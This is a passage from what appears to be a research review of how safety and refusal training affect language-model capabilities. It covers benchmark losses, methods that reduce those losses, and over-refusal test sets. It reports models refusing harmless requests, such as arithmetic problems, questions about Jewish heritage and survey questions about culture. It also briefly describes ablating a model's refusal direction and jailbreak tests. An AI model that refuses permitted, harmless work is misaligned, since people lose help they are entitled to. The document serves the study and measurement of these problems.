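At double strength, Qwen lost 3% of its MMLU score and 20% of its GSM8K score. Zhu and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability slight, which fits the MMLU result but understates the drop on GSM8K. At normal strength, Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 9.5 percentage points and its MMLU score by only one, which is about the size of change that the Sparrow comparison could have missed. A nearly unchanged MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its mathematical ability.

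The result also depends on the model. Llama's MMLU score hardly moved, and its GSM8K score rose by 6% at normal strength but fell below the starting point at double strength. The same procedure lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 12%.

GSM8K may be more sensitive than MMLU because one mistake can ruin a whole solution. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p⁵. A fall in p from 96.2% to 91.9% would then be enough to lower the GSM8K score from 82.2% to 65.5%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can sometimes correct itself, so this is only an approximation. Format is another possible cause, since the scoring program can mark a correct solution wrong if it doesn't recognise the final answer.

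The guessing rate explains much less of the difference. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and counting only the points above that raises Qwen's loss there from 3% to 4.5%, which is still far below 20%.

Scores can even rise for one part of a conversation and fall for another. MT-Bench consists of questions with follow-ups, and another language model grades the replies out of 10. As λ increased from 0 to 2, Qwen's grade for first replies rose from 7.43 to 8.51, while its grade for second replies fell from 7.01 to 5.58. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a car park. When the user then asked for the car colours "from last to first", it ignored the puzzle and ranked colours by their historical popularity.

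Zhu and colleagues traced this loss to the preference data, which contained only single exchanges. When they gave the starting model extra training on longer conversations, the second-reply grade fell only from 7.20 to 7.06. The original drop therefore came mostly from a gap in the data, and a test with one question per conversation would not have shown it.

### Lost variety

All the tests so far reward a right answer or a good reply. They don't measure whether a model can still give many different answers when several would be equally good. Preference training tends to reduce this variety, for a reason that follows from its mathematics. Both Zhu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues give the best possible result of training with a penalty for drift:

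π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has ten equally likely plots for a story, and the reward model rates one of them 2β higher than the rest. After ideal training, the probability of that plot rises from 10% to 45%. If the penalty is halved and the ratings stay the same, it rises to 86%. The reward model rates each story separately, so it cannot reward a set of stories for being varied.

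The same concentration that made the stories more alike raises accuracy on an exam question with one right answer, if the favoured item is that answer. A model that samples its answers at random is then right 45% of the time instead of 10%.

Some of the InstructGPT results show this concentration. To look for bias, Ouyang and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences and measured how evenly each model divided probability between the two, using entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On pairs from Winogender, a dataset about gender and occupations, entropy fell from 0.735 for GPT-3 to 0.503 after training on demonstrations, roughly a change from a 79–21 split to an 89–11 split. The model trained with PPO scored 0.618, and the version with the original text mixed in scored 0.737, about the same as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues observed that the instructed models seemed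 more certain whether or not their choice matched a stereotype. The largest fall came after training on demonstrations, so learning from preferences isn't the only cause of lost variety.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models with aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable answers, and the base models did better. When asked for random numbers, aligned models favoured 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. Their creative writing was more pleasant but less original. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks also tended to do worse on these tasks, so choosing a model by its benchmark scores could mean choosing one whose answers vary less.

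A loss of variety can affect safety as well as performance. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent could obey a rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Nobody could detect this from a single conversation. In their tests, reinforcement learning made Sparrow break its rules less often but rely more on stereotypes when a question was ambiguous.

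### Safety and the rest of preference training

None of these studies isolates how much safety constraints reduce performance, because preference training changes many things at once. A model learns to follow instructions, adopt a tone, write at a certain length and admit uncertainty, and it may also learn to avoid harm. Any of these changes could raise or lower a test score.

The InstructGPT scores are especially poor evidence about safety. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and the finished model usually complied with harmful requests. On an automatic measure of toxic language, it scored 0.234 without special instructions, compared with 0.231 for GPT-3. It scored lower than GPT-3 when the prompt called for respectful language (0.196 against 0.233) and higher when the prompt called for biased language (0.400 against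 0.285). The model had become better at following both kinds of instruction. Its large loss on DROP resulted from that training, and there is little sign that safety caused it.

The other studies have similar limits. Askell and colleagues used a prompt with no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Glaese and colleagues added the reward for following rules to the reward for preferred answers, and Lin and colleagues used a single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues trained on preferences that covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, and didn't test whether the models refused harmful requests. Huang and colleagues trained on refusals alone, which makes it easier to attribute a loss to safety.

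Bai and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of helpfulness and harmlessness training within preference training. They trained some models on helpfulness judgements alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and asked crowdworkers to compare the answers. The models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful answers, while those trained on both remained very helpful. The difference in helpfulness between these models is a better estimate of how much harmlessness training reduces helpfulness than any comparison with a raw model. But Bai and colleagues based their claim of almost no loss in performance on the average accuracy of models trained on both compared with raw models, which shows only the net effect of the two kinds of training.

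## Reasoning models after refusal training

Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thoughts before answering, on refusals alone and found a large loss of accuracy. Later studies suggest that much of this loss came from the way they trained the models.

### The loss on each test

The main model Huang and colleagues studied, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters and was built from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. Reasoning training raised average accuracy on three tests from 40.76% to 63.40%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues measured this share by giving each model 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and having an automatic moderation model judge the answers.

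They then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times and updating every weight. They compared two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal**, which they built, gives every harmful question the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- **SafeChain**, which another team built from the output of a larger DeepSeek model, has long and varied thoughts. In one example, the model considers why someone might want classified details of FBI investigations, what harm could follow and how to decline politely.

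DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, and SafeChain cut them to 30.8%. The table shows accuracy on AIME24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). Losses are in percentage points, with relative losses in brackets.

| Test | Before | After SafeChain | Loss in points | After DirectRefusal | Loss in points |
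|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 40.00% | 30.00% | 10.00 (25%) | 13.33% | 26.67 (67%) |
| GPQA | 58.59% | 51.52% | 7.07 (12%) | 35.35% | 23.24 (40%) |
| MATH500 | 91.60% | 87.40% | 4.20 (5%) | 48.80% | 42.80 (47%) |
| Average | 63.40% | 56.31% | 7.09 (11%) | 32.49% | 30.91 (49%) |

The model lost more on harder tests with SafeChain, but with DirectRefusal the pattern depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the original score. It lost the most points on MATH500, the easiest test, because its original score was highest there, and the largest share of its score on AIME24. The 40% figure for GPQA understates the loss, since guessing earns 25%. The model lost 69% of its margin above guessing, about the same share as on AIME24.

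AIME24 has too few problems to support strong conclusions on its own. The SafeChain loss on it amounts to three problems, but because the average weights the tests equally, those three problems account for 3.3 points of the 7.09-point average loss.

Huang and colleagues tested two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered the scores of both by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.08 points, but the model's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the training itself rather than from any gain in safety.

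The other model, from DeepSeek, answered just two fewer of the 198 questions correctly after SafeChain training, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its accuracy dropped so little because the SafeChain examples, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled its own writing.

A lower harmfulness score can result from lost ability. When asked for a particular Spanish swear word, the original s1.1-32B found it after a long chain of thought. The SafeChain version also tried to answer, but wrongly concluded that no such word existed.

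### Training on unfamiliar text

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea that unfamiliar text causes the loss. (Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers.) Standard training penalises a model by −log p for each token, or piece of a word, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Text that the model would rarely write therefore changes its weights more, including those it uses for mathematics.

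In their method, DGR, the model restates each thought and refusal in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original text. They then train the model as before. They tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, with DirectRefusal and two other datasets. STAR-1 contains reasoning about written safety policies, and R1-ACT follows a fixed sequence of understanding the request, assessing its harm and responding.

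Before refusal training, the model averaged 57.8% on GPQA, MATH500, the GSM8K word problems and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across three safety tests, it gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Share of loss recovered | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
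| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting DirectRefusal made the model slightly less safe, so weaker safety training may explain some of the recovered accuracy. It can't explain the R1-ACT result, where safety stayed the same. Rewriting STAR-1 recovered only a little accuracy and left a loss of 13.7 points, which suggests that unfamiliar wording isn't the only cause.

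Xie and colleagues also increased the amount of DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The model's answers became less similar to the original model's in the first experiment and more similar in the second. Both experiments seem to include the same condition, 600 examples with no rewriting, but its accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second, so some of the differences may be noise.

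The correlation between this shift and the loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the rewriting. Xie and colleagues measured similarity on answers to MATH500, the same test used to measure the loss. A model that fails to solve a problem will usually write something unlike the original correct solution, whatever caused the failure. Rewriting is an intervention, but it changes more than familiarity, because every DirectRefusal example has the same short thought and the rewritten ones are likely to be longer and more varied.

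Some of the lost accuracy may come from models failing to answer rather than reasoning worse. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models often repeated stock refusals on harmless prompts. They use this to explain why the models' answers to MATH500 shared so few words with the original model's, which would mean the models were refusing to do mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so it must often have given no usable answer.

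The limit on output length probably lowered scores too. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, perhaps because s1.1-7B ran out of tokens while reasoning.

They also repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B. GPQA fell by 24.7 points, close to the 23.2 that Huang and colleagues found, but MATH500 fell by 18.2 points instead of 42.8. GSM8K, an easier test of school-level arithmetic, fell by 36 points, from 94.1% to 58.1%, about twice as much as MATH500. Rewriting raised GSM8K to 88.3% and MATH500 to 85.0%, but GPQA only to 47.0%, 13 points below the original model.

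Most of the 1,000 DirectRefusal examples may have been unnecessary. Training s1.1-7B on ten of them raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the other 990 added only about ten percentage points. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 10.2% with the full set.

### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman preserved accuracy by using low-rank training, without rewriting DirectRefusal. They found that full training altered each layer in many independent directions, while earlier work suggested that refusal depends on only a few. Their method freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it. At rank 1, the smallest setting, a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

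They tested models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on AIME24, GPQA and two sets of Python problems, averaging eight attempts at each question. Rank 1 was enough to make the models about as safe as full training did. Accuracy dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming, and rose in others. These results count against the strongest version of Xie and colleagues' explanation, because the same unfamiliar text did little damage when training could change only a small part of the model.

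The two remedies also work together. When Xie and colleagues combined rewritten data with a low-rank update, s1.1-7B averaged 59.2% accuracy, slightly above its original 57.8%, and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. With a low-rank update and the original data, the model also kept its accuracy, but its scores on all three safety tests were the same as before refusal training, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about refusing.

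Low-rank training doesn't protect every ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory predicts that it works when refusal needs few directions in the weights and the ability being preserved uses many. They found it did not work well for models trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Sun, Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a Llama model on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The model's score fell from 67.3% to 57.1% with full training and to 51.2% with low-rank training.

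Other methods change which text the model learns from. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to write its own refusals, filters them with a safety classifier and trains on those that pass. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even self-written examples cause some loss of capability because they stay fixed while the model changes. Its method has the model write new answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, with safety instructions in its prompt, supplies target probabilities for each token. Where the model already agrees with the copy, its weights barely change.

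Fu and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, the model and its safer copy differed most in the first ten tokens, where the model starts to comply or refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 8% of tokens carry 80% of the training signal in this kind of method. Ordinary training weights every token in an example equally, so much of that training may change the model's style without making it safer.

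### Protecting general abilities

Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove the part of each safety update that would affect chosen general abilities. They take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and calculate the direction in which each set would move the weights. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the safety update g becomes

g − U(Uᵀg)

For example, if the protected direction is (1, 0) and the safety update is (3, 4), the model moves by (0, 4). For small steps, this leaves performance on the protected examples unchanged. The protected directions shift as the model learns, so the method recalculates them regularly.

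On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety training lowered the IFEval score from 64.3% to 57.3%, while projection kept it at 63.0%. The score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, fell from 3.3% to 0.8% without projection and rose to 3.6% with it. The score on AdvGLUE, which uses sentences altered to mislead the model, fell from 77.6% to 69.5% without projection and still fell to 69.7% with it. A developer who tested only the abilities the method protected would have missed this loss. The projected model was also slightly less safe, scoring 87.4% instead of 90.5% on a test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals.

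These models didn't have the long reasoning that Huang and colleagues studied, and their mathematics results are weak evidence of how much safety training reduces capability. The Qwen model scored 8.8% on AIME24 after ordinary safety training and 9.2% with projection, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues give no score from before the training.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models with reinforcement learning instead of fixed refusals. A grader model checks whether the thoughts identify the danger, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the thoughts and response agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. The training also includes mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check. When a safety update would reduce performance on those problems, the method removes only the conflicting part of the update.

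Average accuracy on five tests barely changed after refusal training. It rose from 45.9% to 47.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. Some individual scores changed more. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competitive programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. That is a difference of ten problems, which could be chance, and the other two models improved slightly. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by 3.1 points.

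The baseline makes the loss in reasoning performance look smaller, because the safe models had extra training in mathematics and programming and the baseline models had none. In their theory, Sun, Liu and colleagues define the loss at each step against an update that trains reasoning alone. That comparison is fairer, but they report no model fully trained that way. Removing the projection lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%, only 2.2 points below the original model. Most of the improvement over Huang and colleagues' result must therefore come from something other than the projection.

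### Safety or the training recipe

If a model scores near zero or near the guessing rate on a benchmark before refusal training, its score can hardly fall, so the benchmark can show little loss.

| Model | Scores before safety training | Limits on what the tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues' main model | AIME24 40%, GPQA 59%, MATH500 92% | Plenty of room to fall, but each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points |
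| s1.1-7B, used to test rewriting | GPQA 40%, MATH500 81%, GSM8K 81%, MMLU-Pro 29% | GPQA reaches the guessing rate after a fall of 15 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used to test projection | SimpleQA 3%, GPQA 34%, MMLU 74%, IFEval 64%, AdvGLUE 78% | SimpleQA can fall by only 3 points, and GPQA by 9 before it reaches the guessing rate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used to test *SAVeR²* | AIME24 57%, MATH500 93%, LiveCodeBench 40%, HumanEval (Python problems) 90%, MMLU 49% | Small programming tests could miss a loss of several points |

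Anyone who used Huang and colleagues' recipe would get a much worse model. Their tests left enough room for scores to fall, and Xie and colleagues reproduced the GPQA result. The strongest evidence that making a model safer doesn't always cause such a loss comes from changing the recipe while keeping the test. STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's MATH500 score by 27.1 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by only 2.4 points in the *SAVeR²* comparison. The models and evaluation settings differed, but both models became much safer.

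Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, take the opposite view. They define the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and observe that methods for reducing it still left a slight loss. That was a fair summary of the work they covered, up to June 2025, but defining the loss as inevitable doesn't show that it is. In principle, refusing harmful requests needn't lower a mathematics score, and the low-rank results come close to this in practice.

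The newer methods may still leave a small loss. They succeeded mostly on models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and their tests would often miss a difference of two or three points. The largest model in the *SAVeR²* study, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, its only reported test of general ability. On s1.1-32B, rewriting alone left a 13-point loss on GPQA. The most direct test of how much of the original loss was avoidable would be a low-rank update on that model, with or without rewritten data, but none of these studies reports one.

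## Refusals of harmless requests on test sets and in live use

False refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, can lower a model's score on an ordinary capability test. For example, a model that refuses to solve a mathematics problem earns no marks for it. Such refusals are usually very rare on these tests, because hardly any of the questions resemble the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. Researchers have therefore built test sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. Models refuse these far more often, but such prompts are much rarer in everyday use than in the test sets.

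### Why ordinary tests miss most false refusals

Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording, and refusal training can teach a model to react to that wording as well. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o strip the harmful part from each request in a refusal training set. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then trained an "uncensored" Llama model, one with its refusals removed, on the original harmful requests together with ordinary harmless ones. Training raised the model's refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests from 4% to 71%. When GPT-4o reworded the requests to be much less like the originals, the trained model refused 45%.

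Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in the weight changes that training examples produce in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. The changes for harmful prompts resembled those for teaching the model to refuse a harmless lookalike. They were less similar to the changes for teaching it to answer the lookalike, and had little in common with those for plainly harmless prompts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can therefore make it refuse lookalikes too, with little effect on ordinary questions.

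Suppose a model refuses 20% of the harmless requests that look harmful and no others. If one question in a thousand on a capability test looks harmful, these refusals lower the model's score by at most 0.02 percentage points. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, rejected ordinary tests as their main measure for this reason. They argue that a loss on such tests reflects side effects of training, such as forgotten knowledge, rather than the safety mechanism itself. The loss in reasoning accuracy described in the previous section is mostly of that kind.

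### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Some of the safe prompts use a word with two meanings, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" Others involve violent words used figuratively, dangerous-sounding actions against things they can't hurt, or dangerous subjects in harmless contexts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Llama 2 model that declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

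OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts in ten categories such as privacy, violence and deception. Language models wrote harmful prompts, turned them into harmless ones on similar subjects, and filtered out any that still seemed harmful. A subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains the prompts closest to the line between safe and unsafe.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested ways to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, using Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model. They compared XSTest with seven ordinary tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and reasoning. The averages over the seven tests are this report's calculations.

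| Method | How it works | False refusals, seven ordinary tests | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No added protection | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Deep Alignment | Extra training to refuse in mid-answer | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Self-Defense | The model judges its own answer | 1.1% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian | A separate filter model from IBM | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | A separate filter model from Meta | 4.1% | 1.3% |
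| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | Restarts the model's turn partway and looks for a refusal | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Checks the model's internal activity for signs of harm | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The base model refused about 30 times as often on XSTest as on the ordinary tests. Llama Guard 4 showed the opposite pattern, flagging only 1.3% of XSTest but 13.2% of MMLU, the broad academic exam, and 6.7% of a set of Python problems. XSTest can't replace the ordinary tests, because a filter can let harmless but suspicious-looking prompts through and still block ordinary exam questions.

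The figures for the added checks appear to leave out the base model's own refusals, since several are far below 14%. A system with the probe would still refuse the 14% of XSTest that the base model refuses, and the probe would add at most another 0.4%.

Ordinary tests also show false refusals when training goes badly wrong. When Xue and colleagues mixed harmful requests with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, their Llama model refused 96% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They then replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the wording of the harmful requests. Refusals on GSM8K fell to 1%, and the model still resisted most harmful requests. But it refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 17% before any refusal training, so someone who checked only GSM8K would have wrongly concluded that the new data had solved the problem. A Qwen model trained the same way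 refused none of GSM8K and 52% of OR-Bench-Hard, up from 10%.

### The price with a baseline

Refusals of harmless prompts count as a drawback of safety training only if the model would have answered those prompts without it. For a baseline, Yoon and colleagues "ablate" each model. They find the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then remove it from the weights without retraining. The table gives the number of harmless English prompts, out of 100, that each model refused before and after ablation.

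| Model | XSTest, original / ablated | OR-Bench, original / ablated | OR-Bench-Hard, original / ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 10 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 7 | 1 / 0 | 12 / 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 17 / 0 |

On OR-Bench, safety constraints add between 0 and 3 refusals per 100 prompts. On its hard subset, they add between 7 and 22 for the same models. With only 100 prompts per test, a difference of two or three could be chance, but the gap between the standard and hard prompts is too large to be explained that way.

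Llama refused about as many XSTest prompts after ablation as before, but this is weak evidence that safety training caused none of those refusals, because the ablation may have worked badly. It raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful English prompts from 8% to only 30% for Llama, compared with a rise from 5% to 84% for Gemma. The ablated Llama used as the baseline probably still has much of its original safety training, so the table would understate how many refusals that training caused.

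### Disagreement between test sets

Fixed test sets can become outdated as models improve or learn the prompts in training. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new ones instead. To test for false refusals, a language model writes borderline questions based on Wikipedia material, and automatic checks remove unsuitable ones. The system then selects questions that are difficult, varied and unlike existing ones, giving most weight to those that some models answer and others refuse. Two people checked 200 of the 684 selected questions and agreed that 198 were harmless.

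The researchers compared how different tests ranked models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rankings on the new questions had a correlation of 0.60 with those on OR-Bench but −0.16 with those on XSTest. A model's place on XSTest was therefore little help in predicting its place on the new questions, though −0.16 isn't clearly different from zero and so doesn't show that XSTest ranks models backwards. Gemma-3-27B answered 99.7% of the new questions, but in Yoon and colleagues' experiment it refused 15% of XSTest and 22% of OR-Bench-Hard.

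Deniz and colleagues also generated harmful prompts, and found that models that refused more of them tended to refuse more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.836. Our own calculation across all 24 models in their published results gives about 0.77. The Qwen 3.5 models gave safe responses to 98 to 99% of the harmful prompts but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless borderline ones. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 99.3% and 67.8%.

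Some models did well on both. GPT-5 was safe on 96.9% of the harmful prompts and answered 92.8% of the harmless ones, and Claude 4.5 scored 93.2% and 96.8%. Compared with Claude 3.5, Claude 4.5 answered 29 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and was safe on 6 points fewer of the harmful ones. The correlation describes how developers have tended to train models, and it doesn't show that a model must refuse a minimum share of harmless prompts to reach a given level of safety. It may also be stronger because both sets were selected to favour prompts on which models disagree.

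Averaging tests of harmless and harmful requests into one score can hide the relationship between them. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages XSTest, which penalizes refusals of harmless requests, with tests that reward refusals of harmful ones. Among the ten models that Deniz and colleagues could compare, those with higher XSTest scores tended to be less safe on the new harmful prompts (correlation −0.51). If a developer made a model refuse more requests of every kind, its losses on XSTest would offset some of its gains on the other tests.

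### Evidence that the two failures are independent

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas seems to contradict SSP-Bench. They tested 21 models with public weights on both harmless and harmful prompts, and used another language model to classify each response. On OR-Bench, the correlation between false refusals and harmful answers was practically zero (−0.032), and they conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

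| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.38 (recalculated for this report from the published rates). SSP-Bench would predict a negative correlation, although with so few models this one could be chance. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Qwen-2.5-7B remains good evidence that a model can avoid both failures, at least on these prompts.

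The measure of harmful answers is also less reliable than the measure of refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second language model classify the same responses. The false refusal rates measured by the two judges had a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful answers was only 0.356. The judges disagreed most about answers that began with a warning or gave partial help.

Their XSTest figures probably understate false refusals. The rates are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that they divided by all 450 prompts rather than the 250 safe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not 4.2%. The choice of test set still matters after this correction. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but about 3% of those in XSTest, while Teuken, a European model, refused 5% in OR-Bench and 20% in XSTest.

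### Which subjects and languages bear the price

A model with a low average refusal rate can still often refuse people who ask about particular subjects. In SSP-Bench, models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts across all groups in the same dataset. A related Llama model refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in their Jewish heritage.

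Yoon and colleagues tested whether safety constraints reduce helpfulness more in languages other than English. They translated prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, then had GPT-5-mini compare each original model's answers with those of its ablated version. They defined the safety cost as the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-mini found the ablated model more helpful, counting a tie as half. At 50%, neither version was more helpful overall.

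The paper concludes that the safety cost is consistently higher for non-English users, but its results clearly support this for only two of the four models. The average safety cost in the other languages was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Gemma-3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. The difference was 0.6 points for Llama-3.3, and for Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower than in English.

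Even for Gemma-3, the judge preferred the original model to the ablated version, which won about 18% of comparisons in English and 37% in the other languages. The measure therefore doesn't show that safety training made answers worse overall. Part of the gap between English and the other languages came from length, because ablated Gemma's answers were typically 29% shorter than the original's in English but about equally long in the other languages. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the language gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

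They repeated the comparison on 300 ordinary instructions to check whether the gap came from safety training or from general damage caused by ablation. Gemma-3's gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points, and Qwen2.5's disappeared. This supports their view that the gap arises mostly on prompts that look unsafe. A test made of ordinary instructions would therefore have missed most of it.

Refusals accounted for only part of the difference between the original and ablated models. On XSTest and the standard OR-Bench prompts, the two models refused at similar rates in most settings, yet the judge still often preferred one model's answer. When both models answered, the judge most often based its preference on practical detail and breadth of coverage. Counting refusals would miss an answer that complies but leaves out useful steps.

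For the study's cleanest comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, rather than using ablation. One copy also received 20,000 examples without safety content, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. The judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons but only 41.6% in four other languages. By the judge's preferences, safety training made responses worse for English speakers in this experiment. The researchers think that the English safety training had less effect in the other languages, which would also leave speakers of those languages less protected.

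### Refused questions about culture

A model can also refuse to share knowledge it still has. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. An answer that matches the national average scores 1, and the score falls in proportion to the answer's distance from that average. On a scale from 1 to 4, for instance, an answer of 3 scores 0.8 if the national average is 2.4.

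Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues call this difference of 11.5 percentage points a safety tax. This measure compares two kinds of question put to the same model, so it isn't the price of safety as this report defines it.

Their results for successive versions of OLMo-32B come closer to a before-and-after comparison.

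| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of given answers | Accuracy if a refusal scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on instructions | 9.3% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The last column is this report's calculation. A benchmark that scored only the questions a model answered would show an improvement from the first stage to the last, but a user who asked all the questions would get about a fifth fewer accurate answers. Some of the rise in refusals may have causes other than safety training, since these stages also train a model to do many other things.

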